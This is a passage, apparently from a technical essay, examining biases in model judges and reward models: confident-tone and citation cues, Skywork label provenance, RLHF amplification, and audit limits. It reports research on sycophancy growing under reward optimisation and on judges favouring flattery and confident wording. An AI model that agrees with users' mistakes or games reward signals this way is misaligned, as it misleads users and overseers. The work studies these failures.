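| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 3.1% | 5.9% | 19.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 10.6% | 11.6% | 15.1% |
| o4-mini | 5.6% | 10.3% | 8.8% |

Training a model specifically to judge can make these biases worse. A confident tone caused Prometheus-7B, an open model trained this way, to get wrong 68.4% of the verdicts it had otherwise gotten right.

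The lower rates in the table may contain a lot of noise, because a judge's verdicts can also change at random. Across all 12 cues, Claude 3.7 Sonnet switched 384 verdicts from right to wrong and 291 from wrong to right. GPT-3.5 Turbo switched 1,087 from right to wrong and only 118 from wrong to right, which is much harder to explain by chance.

In *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026) account for verdicts that change even without a cue by sending each original prompt twice. They subtract the share of verdicts that change on plain repetition from the share that change when they add the cue. Their cues come from a catalogue in *JUSTICE OR PREJUDICE?* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2024). They tested seven language models and eight typed decision models, which return a probability for each permitted answer instead of writing text. Perplexity's Decider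 is one of the typed decision models.

They also put the invented citations on the better response as well as the worse one. The typical decision model was right 66% of the time without a citation, 81% with one on the worse response and 41% with one on the better response, so it was penalising whichever response had the citation. JudgeBiasBench adds references only to the worse response, so a judge that penalises them would look robust there, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 3.1% could mean either that it ignores references or that it penalises them. The 2026 language models also chose the better response less often when it had a citation. Some of the invented citations were implausible, though, and only a test with real ones could show whether penalising them is a mistake.

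A claim that most people preferred the worse response biased five of the eight decision models but none of the five language models from 2026. The claim changed 6 in 100 of Qwen3.8-27B's verdicts beyond chance, compared with 26 and 27 in 100 for two decision models that Perplexity and Cloudflare built from it. Converting a model into a specialised judge can therefore add a bias that the original model barely has. Position bias affected all eight decision models, but it changed at most 6 verdicts in 100 for the 2026 language models, compared with 37 and 21 for the two older language models.

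Emotional tone had the largest effect. Rewriting the better answer to sound cheerful, sad, angry or fearful cut the typical decision model's accuracy from 99% to 42%, and the 2026 language models were biased too. Part of this drop could be justified, because the better answers in this test were better mainly for their clarity, and an angry explanation of a sum may be less clear.

People respond to several of these cues. Lukassen and colleagues cite an experiment by Guiming Chen and colleagues in which fake references swayed both human and model judges. Jurors tend to find confident witnesses more believable. In Solomon Asch's experiments of the 1950s, many people went along with a group that gave a plainly wrong answer about the length of a line, though following a majority can be sensible if the majority is real and knows the subject. We can't tell whether models are more susceptible than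 people without human verdicts on the same benchmark items.

### Searching for biases without a name

All these tests look for biases that somebody has already thought of. *BIASSCOPE* (Lai, Ou and colleagues, 2026) automates the search for new ones. A larger model rewrites wrong answers to exploit a known bias, the judge under test explains its mistaken verdicts, and the larger model looks for new biases in those explanations. The method confirms a candidate bias if rewriting wrong answers to exploit it raises the judge's error rate on a separate test.

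The search confirmed between 14 and 48 biases in each of seven small open models. These included preferences for novel information and for answers that repeat the source text exactly. But the search counted a bias as confirmed if the error rate rose at all, so some of these biases may be chance results. The model with 48 biases was wrong 48.6% of the time before the rewriting began, which is hardly better than guessing. The search confirmed fewer biases in the larger models of the same series.

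### When one judge supplies every label

If half of all annotators favour a confident tone by 0.4 on the Bradley–Terry scale and the other half dislike it by 0.2, the bias in the pooled labels from 40 annotators will usually be close to the average of 0.1. A developer who relies on one model judge might instead get a bias of 0.4 or −0.2 in every label. Replacing the judge then changes all later labels at once, much as Sunkavalli's scores shifted between model versions.

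A panel of judges reduces some biases more than others. If each judge favours only its own responses, the biases of judges from different developers partly cancel out, because each model is favoured by one judge. With family bias, a panel of three Claude judges and one Mistral judge has three judges that favour Claude's responses and only one that favours Mistral's. If most judges share a bias, such as a preference for long answers, Zhang and colleagues warn that their consensus will preserve it.

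The formula for annotators who share working conditions also applies to judges. Ten judges whose errors correlate at 0.6 are equivalent to 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.6), or about 1.6, independent judges. The 0.6 is illustrative, but there is evidence that judges' errors overlap heavily. Lukassen and colleagues separately estimated, for decision models and for 2026 language models, how likely each prompt was to make a judge change its verdict, and the two sets of estimates correlated at 0.95. Five of the eight decision models descend from the Qwen family, which could explain some similarity among them, but the language models came from four developers.

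They also cite Rao and Callison-Burch's grading study, which found that when Jev, a decision model from the company TypeSafe, was most confident and wrong, about 96% of the language models' verdicts repeated its answer. "Wrong" here means that Jev's answer differed from the human label. When nearly every model rejects a label, the annotator may have made the mistake.

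## Tracing a bias to human labels, pretraining or judge training

A model judge and human annotators may both prefer longer answers even if the judge didn't learn this preference from people. It could have come from pretraining, when a language model first learns to predict text, or from a quirk of the model's later training as a judge. A researcher needs three kinds of evidence to conclude that a bias was inherited from human labels. First, the training labels have to contain the bias. Second, people have to show it on counterfactual pairs, which are two versions of a response that differ in only one feature, because in ordinary labels the longer answer may have been chosen for its content. Third, the model's bias has to change when the labels change.

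None of these is enough alone. For example, a developer can train away a bias that the labels never caused, so removing a bias this way doesn't show where it came from. Together, these separate four outcomes.

| Outcome | People | The model |
|---|---|---|
| Inherited | Show the bias in the labels and on controlled pairs | Shows it about as strongly, and changes with the labels |
| Enlarged | Show the bias | Shows it clearly more strongly |
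| Same name, different cause | Show something similar, for reasons such as fatigue | Shows it for reasons of its own |
| New | Do not show it, or have no occasion to | Shows it |

Position bias in Kirin's evaluator had a different cause from position bias in people, since it appeared and disappeared during training on shuffled data. Self-preference is the obvious candidate for a new bias. A bias from pretraining is harder to classify. It may well be human in origin, because people wrote most of the text a model learns from, but it did not come through the labels, so cleaning them would not remove its source.

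### Planting a bias in the labels

Planting a bias in the labels is the most direct way to test whether labels can cause it. In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) removed every example containing the formatting they were studying from a public preference dataset. They then added a few pairs of answers that were identical except for a list or some bold text, and always labeled the formatted answer as preferred. They trained a reward model on each mixture and tested it on 200 new pairs of the same kind.

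| Biased pairs added, as a share of the data | Chooses the version with a list | Chooses the version with bold text |
|---|---|---|
| None | 51.0% | 57.5% |
| 0.14% | 71.5% | 61.0% |
| 0.35% | 74.0% | 66.0% |
| 0.70% | 77.5% | 88.0% |
| 1.40% | 79.5% | not reported |

Adding about 100 pairs to a dataset of at most 71,600 was enough to move the preference for lists by 20 points. But these pairs had an unusually strong influence because they all pointed the same way and the rest of the data contained no lists. In ordinary labels, lists win only some comparisons, and the two responses usually differ in other ways too.

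The reward model chose bold text in 57.5% of 200 test pairs before its preference data included any bold text. That is only just outside the range expected by chance, but it may reflect a preference that the underlying Llama model already had.

In *From Constitutions to Control*, Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026) trained standard reward models on labels that they had deliberately skewed by gender, and the models largely reproduced the skew.

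Both experiments show that labels can produce a bias, but not that labels produced the biases of existing models. The human comparison needed to show that is often missing. For example, Zhang and colleagues report that GPT-4 prefers answers with emojis and links while people do not, which would make this a new bias. GPT-4 chose the version with the emoji in 87% of controlled pairs, but people were never shown those pairs. The evidence about people comes from votes on ordinary answers that differed in many ways.

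### Five features on controlled pairs

Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, collected human judgments on controlled pairs. They studied five features: length, structure (mainly lists), jargon, sycophancy and vagueness, which here means mentioning many points without saying anything specific about them.

To make a pair, GPT-4o rewrote an answer to add a feature, such as jargon, and then rewrote the result to take the feature out again. The researchers compared the two rewrites and set the original aside, so that any side effects of rewriting would be present in both versions. (For removing structure, their appendix prints the instruction for removing flattery. This is probably a slip in the appendix, but if they really used it, the "unstructured" answers may have kept some structure.)

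They had three people judge each of 100 pairs per feature and took the majority view. Online participants in the United States and Britain judged four of the features. The vagueness pairs concerned language-processing research and needed specialists, so the researchers judged those themselves. This is a weakness because they knew what they were looking for.

Two measures summarise the results. Let Δs be the score of the version with the feature minus the score of the version without it, and let H be 1 if most people preferred the version with the feature and 0 otherwise. Over N pairs,

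skew = (1/N) × Σ 1[Δs > 0]

miscalibration = (1/N) × Σ |1[Δs > 0] − H|

where 1[Δs > 0] is 1 if the model scores the version with the feature higher. Skew is therefore how often the model picks that version, and miscalibration is how often the model and the human majority pick differently. Suppose a model picks the longer version in 60 of 100 pairs and people do so in 34. If people's 34 are all among the model's 60, miscalibration is 26%. If the two sets do not overlap at all, it is 94%. A model can also have exactly the human skew and still disagree with people on many individual pairs.

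The study tested four reward models, built on Llama and Gemma and trained on the public Skywork collection. On average, the models disagreed with the human majority in 39.4% of cases.

| Feature | People choose the version with it | Reward models choose it |
|---|---|---|
| Structure | about as often as the models | 89.5% |
| Length | 33.7% | 60.1% |
| Jargon | 20.9% | 47.5% |
| Vagueness | much less often than the models | about 61% |
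| Sycophancy | about 50% | somewhat less often than people |

These figures suggest that the models inherited their preference for structure from people, who like it as much as the models do. The models chose jargon slightly less than half the time, so they don't favor it, but they lack people's strong dislike of it. Models and people disagreed on more than 50% of jargon pairs (the miscalibration rate). Two judges choosing independently at the same rates would disagree on about 49%, so the reward models' choices on jargon were no guide to people's.

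People rejected the longer version two times out of three here, although annotators in Mikhailov and colleagues' data chose the longer response 60% of the time. The two findings are compatible because GPT-4o produced the longer versions here and was told to change only the length. The reward models seem to have learned from ordinary data that longer answers tend to win, and to have applied this to padded answers too.

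Three prompted judges, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, differed from people most on length and vagueness. They also preferred the flattering version in about 75% to 85% of cases, compared with about 50% for people. The reward models, given the same pairs, did not favour flattery more than people did. On this evidence, a developer who replaced these human annotators with prompted judges would get labels that favour flattery more. The judges' makers have not published the training data, so the source of this preference is unknown.

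### From the labels to the reward model's choices

Bharadwaj and colleagues then looked for the source of the reward models' biases in 2,500 examples from the Skywork data. When only one of the two responses was structured, it won 65.5% of the time. The figure for jargon was 54.4%.

They also correlated each feature with preferences on the controlled pairs. The mean correlation over the five features was −0.12 for people and +0.36 for a strong reward model, so on average people slightly disfavoured these features and the model favoured them. This difference in direction is more important than the difference in size, which the researchers describe by saying the features are nearly three times as predictive of the model's choices. The human average also combines opposing preferences, because people liked structure and disliked jargon.

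They conclude that standard training magnifies small imbalances in the data. That may be right, but a reward model's choices can look more extreme than the labels even if it has copied them perfectly. In Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk's calculation, a reward model that fits the labels exactly turns a 65.5% preference for structure into a lead of ln(0.655 / 0.345), or about 0.64. If two answers are otherwise equal, the structured one always scores 0.64 higher, so the model's skew is 100% even though it hasn't magnified the preference in the labels.

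People vary from one judgment to the next and a reward model does not, so the two percentages measure different things. Taking the majority of three people's choices narrows the gap only a little, raising the human figure from 65.5% to about 73%. A fairer test of whether reward models enlarge a human bias would compare the size of the score difference with the log-odds of the human choices. This difference in variability does not explain the result for length, where reward models and people leaned in opposite directions.

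### Who labelled the training pairs

The 65.5% figure supports the claim that the bias was inherited from people only if people chose the winning responses. Bharadwaj and colleagues refer to what "human annotators selected", but *Skywork-Reward* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) lists the source of each part of the collection.

| Source | Pairs | Share | What decided the winner |
|---|---|---|---|
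| HelpSteer2 | 7,221 | 8.8% | Helpfulness scores from people |
| OffsetBias | 8,504 | 10.4% | GPT-4 |
| WildGuardMix | 6,709 | 8.2% | A fixed rule (see below) |
| Magpie, four datasets | 59,539 | 72.6% | ArmoRM, a reward model |

According to *WildGuard* (Rao, Han and colleagues, 2024), GPT-4 assigned the labels in the WildGuardMix training set, such as whether a prompt was harmful and whether a response was a refusal. People then checked 500 items and agreed with GPT-4 on 82% to 95% of them, depending on the label. Liu and colleagues therefore overstate the human role when they list the dataset's annotator as human. The Skywork team turned the labels into preferences by applying a rule, without any annotator comparing the two responses: a refusal beats compliance if the prompt is harmful and loses to it if the prompt is harmless.

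People's judgments directly decided about 9% of the pairs. The four reward models used a later version of the dataset, after the developers had removed about 5,000 Magpie pairs that overlapped with a benchmark, but this hardly changes the share. If the 2,500 examples are a random sample, people directly decided only about 235 of them, and only some of those pairs will have differed in structure.

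Human preferences may also have reached the collection through the labels used to train ArmoRM. *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts* (2024), which introduced ArmoRM, describes training it on eight datasets of scores for 19 qualities and ten datasets of comparisons. A preference that arrived this way would have passed through at least one other model, which could have weakened it, strengthened it or added something to it.

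ArmoRM seems to have had peculiarities. The Skywork team noticed that it often rated answers from a small Llama model above those from much larger ones. They suspected a rating bias and subtracted a fixed amount from the smaller model's scores before deciding which pairs to keep. In formatting tests by Zhang and colleagues, ArmoRM chose bold text 98% of the time but lists only 50.5% of the time, which is about neutral. If it did not favor lists themselves, the structured answers in Skywork may have won because they were better or because they also used bold text.

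The data therefore show that a reward model learned a bias from labels that mostly came from other models, but not that the bias originated with people. Structure may be an exception, because the controlled pairs provide separate evidence that people share that bias.

Skywork was not unusual in this. Liu's team describe a mixture of about 700,000 pairs for which GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 supplied more than half the labels. The successor collection in *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) has 40 million pairs, most of them labelled by models guided by a smaller set that people had verified. Anyone tracing a bias in a recent open reward model will first need to find out whether people or models made the labels.

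### Retraining against a feature

The last part of *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* changes the labels and measures the effect on the bias. The researchers took Skywork pairs in which neither response had a given feature, such as jargon, and had GPT-4o add the feature to the losing response. The new pairs taught the reward model to prefer the original winner to a response with the feature. They made between 500 and 1,000 such pairs per feature, and for structure and jargon they also added 250 ordinary examples from Chatbot Arena.

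| Feature | Change in skew, points | Change in miscalibration, points | 95% interval for miscalibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | −29.8 | −22.7 | −36.0 to −9.4 |
| Jargon | −25.8 | −17.0 | −31.1 to −2.9 |
| Length | −15.2 | −3.4 | −17.8 to +11.0 |
| Sycophancy | −7.9 | +3.8 | −11.0 to +18.7 |
| Structure | −10.0 | +4.7 | −5.4 to +14.9 |

Average miscalibration fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and the average gap between the models' skew and people's fell from 20.5 points to 10.0. Scores on RewardBench barely changed. Training on length, jargon and vagueness together also reduced the preference for jargon to just over 23%, close to the human 20.9%, and the preference for length to 45.2%, still well above the human 33.7%.

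Agreement with people clearly improved only for vagueness and jargon. For structure and sycophancy, it got worse if anything, as expected. The reward models already liked these features no more than people did, but the version with the feature always loses in the new pairs, so training on them lowers the models' preference regardless of how much people like the feature. A developer should therefore measure people's preference first.

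The retraining is weaker evidence about where the biases came from than it looks. A few hundred pairs changed the models' preferences substantially, so new labels can change these biases. But the retraining would probably have had the same effect even if the original labels had not caused them.

Training can also strengthen one bias while reducing others. Zhang and colleagues compared a reward model called FsfairX with a version that other researchers had retrained to reduce several known biases. The preference for bold text fell from 95.5% to 77.5%, but the preference for lists rose from 68.5% to 84%. Comparing a model before and after a stage of training is a good way to find what that stage contributed. Lukassen and colleagues did this with two specialised judges and the Qwen model they were built on.

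### What a reward model brings from pretraining

Shapira and colleagues argue that if RLHF amplifies sycophancy without creating it, the source must be the learned reward, and that a bias in the reward comes from the people who gave the feedback. Their argument deliberately assumes unlimited labels and a reward model flexible enough to fit them. Under those assumptions, only the people giving feedback could bias the reward. Real reward models have limited data and capacity. They also start out as pretrained language models, so most of what they contain is in place before training on the labels begins.

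In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) used ten leading reward models to score single words as answers to 54 prompts, such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" They compared scores for words from two psychological word lists, one about individual achievement (agency), such as "success" and "freedom", and one about relationships (communion), such as "love" and "family". Reward models built on Llama ranked agency words higher and communion words lower than those built on Gemma did. The pattern reversed for prompts about the *worst* thing, so the models were not just reacting to familiar words.

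Different developers had trained these models, so the researchers also trained a Llama model and a Gemma model themselves, using the same preference pairs and the same method. If the labels were the only source of a reward model's values, the two should have ended up alike. The gap between them was widest at the start and narrowed early on, but with Skywork's 77,000 pairs it stopped narrowing about a third of the way through training and remained until the end.

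The difference between Llama and Gemma shrank with more data, becoming small at around 100,000 pairs from another collection. A Qwen model still differed from both after that many pairs. Two reward models from the GRM series showed a large gap after more than 630,000 pairs, possibly because their training method deliberately preserves the base model's ability to write text.

The same difference was present before any preference training. To measure it, Christian and colleagues treated the step from Gemma to Llama as if RLHF had produced it, and worked out which words the reward would have had to favour. If Gemma gives a word probability p and Llama gives it q, the word's score is

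½ (p + q) × (ln q − ln p).

The second factor is positive if Llama gives the word a higher probability. The first keeps the score near zero for words that neither model is likely to use. A word with p = 0.10 and q = 0.40 scores 0.25 × 1.39, or about 0.35, while a word with probabilities of one in a trillion and one in a billion scores almost zero, even though the second probability is a thousand times the first. Of more than 85,000 possible answers to the "greatest thing" prompt, "Freedom" ranked first and "Love" second from last. "Freedom" also scored higher than "Love" in all 21 pairings of a Llama with a Gemma model, and the gap mostly grew with model size.

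The study shows that two reward models trained on identical labels can have different preferences, so a bias in a reward model is not enough to show that its labels had the same bias. But one-word answers are a narrow test, and agency and communion are values rather than rating biases, so the study doesn't show that a preference for long answers comes from pretraining. Two of the four reward models in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* were smaller GRM models, which, according to Christian's account of the series, had trained on about 632,000 pairs from other sources before they trained on Skywork. An imbalance in Skywork therefore cannot fully explain their preferences.

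*Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky, 2025) measured 32 cognitive biases, which are closer to survey biases. One is anchoring, in which an irrelevant number pulls an estimate towards it. Each test compares answers to a neutral prompt with answers to a prompt containing a biasing cue, such as "Do you intend to allocate more than 74%?" before a question about how much to allocate.

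Cross-tuning swaps the training data of two models. OLMo-7B and T5-11B each come with a published set of instructions and example answers for teaching the model to follow requests. The researchers trained each model on each set three times, with different random seeds. If the instruction data caused the biases, models trained on the same data should have similar bias profiles, whereas if pretraining caused them, models with the same pretrained base should have similar profiles.

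Grouping the models by base model fit better than grouping them by instruction data. On a measure of fit that runs from −1 to 1, grouping by base scored 0.104, grouping by instruction data scored 0.028 and grouping at random scored 0.014. A method that looked for the two most natural groups without using these labels also scored 0.104. The same pattern appeared in versions of Llama 2 and Mistral that other people had trained.

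A score of 0.104 still means loose groups, and individual biases changed noticeably from seed to seed. The models are old and small, and the swapped data were example answers, not preference labels. Itzhak and colleagues see pretraining as the main source of such biases, with later training adjusting how they appear. That seems a fair reading for these models, but recent models undergo far heavier later training, which could contribute more to their biases.

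### Position and length bias inside a judge

All these studies infer a cause from a model's inputs and outputs. Mukherjee and Sitaram (2026), in *Opening LLM Judges*, instead edited the internal activity of 41 open judges while the judges compared two answers, and checked whether the verdict changed.

Position bias depended partly on a small number of attention heads, the components that let a model relate one part of a text to another. Switching off the most important ones reduced the bias by 33% to 54%, while switching off heads at random reduced it by about 3%. Switching off heads that the researchers had picked out on one benchmark also reduced the bias by 51% on others, so the heads' effect was not specific to one set of questions.

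In each judge, the researchers found a pattern of internal activity, called a direction, that tracks the length of an answer. Removing it changed their measure of length bias from 0.41 to −0.11, a slight bias the other way. A direction from one judge could also shift another judge's scores. This suggests that judges represent length in similar ways, which could happen if they all learned from similar text.

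The attention heads are consistent with the view that position bias has different causes in models and in survey respondents. But locating a bias within a model does not show when in training it arose. To find that out, researchers would have to look for the same heads and directions in a base model before and after training it as a judge.

Removing the length direction did not make the judges agree with people more often. A judge that stops favouring long answers still has to recognise the better one. In the same study, 50 judges were tested on a benchmark designed so that the more attractive answer is usually the worse one. They agreed with the human labels only 45.6% of the time, even after averaging over both answer orders. A small classifier trained on the same judges' internal activity and some human labels agreed 84.6% of the time.

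Much of that gain came from length, since choosing the shorter answer scores about 80% on this benchmark. After the researchers removed length and eight other surface features, the classifier still reached 68.6%, compared with 50.7% when they trained it on shuffled labels. So the judges contained some information about which answer was better that their verdicts did not reflect. On benchmarks where length barely predicts the right answer, the classifier did no better than averaging the judge's verdicts over both answer orders.

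## Correcting biased ratings and biased labels

The US government adjusts hospitals' scores on HCAHPS, its national patient survey, because some patients answer more generously than others. According to HCAHPS's *Patient-mix Coefficients for October 2026* (2026), patients aged 55 to 64 were 4.18 percentage points more likely than those aged 85 and over to give nurses' communication the top answer, "always". The adjusted score is

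y′ = y + a₁(h₁ − m₁) + a₂(h₂ − m₂) + …

where y is the hospital's score before this adjustment. Each h is the hospital's average on one patient trait, m is the national average, and a is the adjustment for that trait. For this age group, a is −4.18 points and m is 12.55%. A hospital with 32.55% of its patients in the group therefore loses 0.84 points (4.18 × 0.20).

If nurses communicate better with people in their fifties than with people in their nineties, the adjustment subtracts too much and the published score is slightly too low. That error affects only the score. A correction to a reward model has larger consequences, because the developer then trains another model to score highly on it. Length control and the minority veto mainly change an estimate, as the hospital adjustment does, while retraining on counterfactual pairs changes the reward model itself. Judging each pair in both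 orders can do either.

### How training enlarges a small gap

If two responses are equally good, but one has a feature that annotators slightly favour and that adds 0.2 to its Bradley–Terry score, the labels split 55:45, which would be a five-point error in an opinion poll.

If RLHF ran until it could improve no further, the result would be

probability after training ∝ starting probability × exp(reward / β),

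where β is again the strength of the penalty for diverging from the starting model. With β at 0.1, the favoured response gains a factor of exp(0.2 / 0.1), or about 7.4, over the other. If the two were equally likely at the start, the model now produces the favoured one 88% of the time.

Training adds the reward gap divided by β to the model's log-odds of producing one response over the other. The reward gap equals the log-odds of the labels, so a β of 1 would reproduce the 55:45 split, and smaller values exaggerate it.

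| β | Favoured response after training |
|---|---|
| 1 | 55% |
| 0.5 | 60% |
| 0.2 | 73% |
| 0.1 | 88% |
| 0.05 | 98% |

These figures describe an ideal end point, and real training usually stops short of it. They also depend on the favoured response's starting probability. If it begins at 1%, a β of 0.1 raises it only to about 7%. The effect of β also depends on the scale of the rewards, since halving every reward is equivalent to doubling β.

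### When training makes a model more sycophantic

With only two responses, the one with the higher reward gains. A real model can agree with a user's mistake in many ways, some of which score much better than others. Shapira and colleagues prove that agreement grows exactly when the average of exp(reward / β) is higher among the agreeing responses than among the correcting ones. (They use β for the reciprocal of the β used here.)

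This average weights the highest scores heavily. For example, suppose every correcting response scores 1.0, while nine in ten agreeing responses score 0.8 and the tenth scores 1.3. Agreeing responses therefore score lower on average, at 0.85. If the model starts out agreeing 20% of the time, gentle training with β at 1 reduces that to about 18%. With β at 0.1, the rare high-scoring responses dominate and agreement rises to 35%, though a developer who compared only the average rewards would have predicted a fall.

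The size of the change also depends on how consistently the starting model responds. If the model almost always corrects a particular mistake, training can reinforce only the few responses that agree with it.

Shapira and colleagues tested how often rewards favour agreement, using factual questions in which the user also stated a wrong belief. For each question, they instructed a model to write 64 answers agreeing with the user and 64 correcting the user, then scored them with public reward models. On roughly 30–40% of the questions, the agreeing answers had the higher average score. Answers written without those instructions might score differently, but the scores did predict the effect of selecting answers by reward. When the researchers sampled several ordinary answers and kept the one with the highest reward, larger samples increased sycophancy on the questions where agreement had scored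 higher and reduced it on the others.

They also derive the smallest penalty on agreement that stops it from growing:

penalty = β × ln(average exp(reward / β) for agreeing responses ÷ the same average for correcting ones),

or zero if this is negative. In the example with β at 0.1, the penalty is about 0.076, and agreement stays at 20%. The penalty preserves the starting model's sycophancy, so a model that was already too agreeable remains so. It also requires a reliable way to detect agreement and to know which user beliefs are false. Shapira and colleagues did not train a model with it.

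### A length penalty that damaged accuracy

A penalty on agreement or length targets only that feature, so training still rewards everything else that raises the score. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) argue in *Reward Bias Substitution* that removing one bias can therefore push a model towards another.

The researchers trained Llama 3.2 3B, a small open model, using a Skywork reward model. Llama wrote four answers to each prompt, and training reinforced those that scored above the average of the four. In some runs, the researchers subtracted 4 or 8 points of reward for every 100 tokens (words or pieces of words). They ran each setting four times.

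They then gave the models 1,000 multiple-choice questions and 1,000 open trivia questions. For the trivia, each model also stated the probability that its answer was right.

| Measure | Before training | No penalty | Penalty of 4 | Penalty of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average length, tokens | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| Multiple-choice accuracy | 60% | 61% | 61% | 62% |
| Trivia accuracy | 56% | 56% | 52% | 41% |
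| Average stated confidence | 81% | 80% | 82% | 84% |
| Calibration error | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.41 |

Calibration error is the typical gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy. Responses got shorter, as intended, and multiple-choice scores held steady, so a developer who checked only those two measures would have seen no problem. Training without the penalty barely changed trivia accuracy and confidence, which suggests that the penalty caused the damage.

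The evidence that the model swapped length for confidence is weaker. Its stated confidence rose by four points while its accuracy fell by 15, so it became more overconfident mainly because it was wrong more often. Lamparth and colleagues suggest that the penalty discouraged hedging, which adds words and which reward models already tend to score lower. They did not test whether the model relied more on sounding confident, and the penalty may have harmed accuracy in some other way. The size of the accuracy drop is also very uncertain, with a 95% interval of 29% to 52% for trivia accuracy across the four runs with the strongest penalty. The experiment covered one small model and one reward model. The researchers also measured sycophancy and found no clear change.

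### Why a fixed audit set cannot settle the matter

Developers usually check a corrected reward model on an audit set, a fixed collection of prompts and responses such as RewardBench. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score computed on such a set can always show whether a bias is gone or has only moved, even if the auditor knows the true quality of every response in the set.

Their proof uses a simple reward that adds up three features, which can stand for length, confidence and accuracy. Accuracy is the only one that matters to users. The correction deletes length from the reward. In this setting, the deletion changes the trained model's averages by

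change in accuracy = −cov(length, accuracy) / β

change in confidence = −cov(length, confidence) / β,

where each covariance (cov) is positive if the two features rise together in the *starting model's* answers and negative if one falls as the other rises. If that model's longer answers tend to be more accurate, training had been improving accuracy by rewarding length, and the correction takes this benefit away. Four starting models give four outcomes:

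| Longer answers from the starting model are | Accuracy after the correction | Confidence after the correction | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| less accurate, equally confident | rises | unchanged | Success |
| less accurate, less confident | rises | rises | Success with a side effect |
| slightly more accurate, less confident | falls slightly | rises | Bias substitution |
| more accurate, equally confident | falls | unchanged | Over-correction |

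The reward model, the correction and the audit set are the same in every row, so every audit score is the same too. (In the proof itself, length and confidence rise together where they are related, so the correction *lowers* confidence. The formal definition of substitution counts a change in either direction, which is broader than the ordinary meaning of the word.)

The theorem rules out a guarantee, but audit scores can still be informative. Lamparth and colleagues cite an experiment by Wen and colleagues in which accuracy on RewardBench correlated at 0.61 to 0.75 with how well optimisation against the reward model worked. The proof also assumes that the audit responses differ from the starting model's own. A developer who audits the starting model's answers can reweight them by exp(reward / β) to estimate what training will produce. That estimate becomes unreliable when training favours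 answers the starting model rarely writes.

An audit that pools responses to different prompts can make a length correction look more effective than it is. One published correction fits the trend between length and reward over a whole set of responses and subtracts it. Lamparth and colleagues applied it to five reward models, then had each one choose the best of 64 answers to every prompt. Across all the AlpacaEval responses, the average strength of the correlation between length and reward fell from .316 to .037. But among answers to the same prompt, which are the only ones a reward model compares when choosing, it rose slightly, from .103 to .116. On a set of mathematics problems, one reward model's choices fell from 71.5% correct to 67.9%. On AlpacaEval, the correction improved the win rate for two reward models and reduced it for two others.

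The researchers also reviewed 30 published works on removing biases from preference learning. None reported enough evidence that it had removed a bias without creating another problem, though some of the methods may well work. In five, true quality fell in at least one setting, although the evidence for two of these comes from the new tests, and some of the same researchers had developed one of those two methods. Another 12 found improvement in the trained model's answers but did not track enough other features, and the remaining 13 lacked a suitable measure of the change in quality.

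### Testing the trained model's own outputs

Lamparth and colleagues propose moving the test to the answers the model gives after training. The developer optimises the same starting model twice, once with the original reward and once with the corrected one. For this, the developer can use a short training run, or sample many answers and keep the highest-scoring one. The developer then measures the change in real quality and in features that the correction did not target. The researchers recommend tracking at least length, confidence and sycophancy.

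They prove that these measurements are enough to separate the four outcomes in the table. In their experiment, they measured quality with trivia questions and confidence with stated probabilities, which let them find a problem that the multiple-choice test had missed.

Because the starting model can change the outcome, they advise repeating the test with at least two models from different families. Developers should also report how widely the reward scores spread before and after the correction. A correction that halved every reward would leave the rankings, and therefore ranking accuracy, unchanged. But it would shrink a reward gap of 0.2 to 0.1, and with β at 0.1 the favoured response would appear 73% of the time instead of 88%. The correction might then appear to work only because the training was weaker.

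If quality falls after the correction, the developer can try removing only part of the bias. An improvement at, say, half strength means the full correction went too far. If no strength helps, the correction is probably removing something useful, such as the information in longer answers.

The test requires an independent measure of quality, which is easy to get for trivia but hard to get for advice about grief. A model judge with the same biases as the reward model would miss the problem. The test also covers only the features on the developer's list, so the correction could still shift the bias to a feature that nobody measured.

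### Weighting annotators to match a population

Survey researchers correct an unrepresentative sample by weighting each group by its share of the population divided by its share of the sample. Eckman, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning NLP Models with Target Population Perspectives using PAIR*, applied this method to labels for offensive tweets. They simulated a population split evenly between people who are quicker and slower to see offence, and an annotator pool in which the slower type made up two-thirds. The weights are 0.5 / 0.667 = 0.75 for the slower type and 0.5 / 0.333 = 1.5 for the quicker type. Only the ratio of the weights matters, so they included every label from the quicker type twice.

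Classifiers trained on the weighted labels predicted the share of people who would find a tweet offensive about as well as classifiers trained on a representative pool. Without weighting, the predictions got worse as the difference between the two types grew. Weighting hardly affected the classifiers' accuracy at deciding whether a tweet was offensive, since a small shift in the predicted share seldom changes the yes-or-no answer. For hate speech, which was rare in the data, weighting clearly helped only on the tweets that divided annotators most.

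Eckman and colleagues did not train reward models, but the distinction between accuracy and predicted shares matters for those models too. If 50% of one half of the population and 56% of the other half prefer a response, the correct share is 53%. A pool that draws two-thirds of its labelers from the first half gives 52%. The same response wins, but the one-point error in the labels grows to eight points in the trained model. With β at 0.1 and equal starting odds, the model would produce the response 69% of the time instead of 77%.

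Weighting requires knowing the relevant traits of the annotators and how common those traits are in the population. It cannot represent a group with no annotators, and if a group has very few, it magnifies their personal quirks. It also cannot correct for traits that nobody recorded. *Do Differential Response Rates to Patient Surveys Between Organizations Lead to Unfair Performance Comparisons?*, a study of English cancer patients, found that hospitals' response rates were associated with their scores, and that known patient characteristics did not substantially explain the association. *Effects of Survey Mode, Patient Mix, and Nonresponse on CAHPS Hospital Survey Scores* (Elliott, Zaslavsky and colleagues, 2009) found that in the American hospital survey, adjusting for patient traits already removed any nonresponse bias that weighting could have removed.

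Chatbot ratings are hard to correct for the same reason. A company can weight them by topic or country, but a satisfied user who leaves no rating may match a dissatisfied user who does on both. Weighting also doesn't correct a bias that every group shares, such as a liking for padded answers, and with a single model judge there are no groups to weight.

### Asking again

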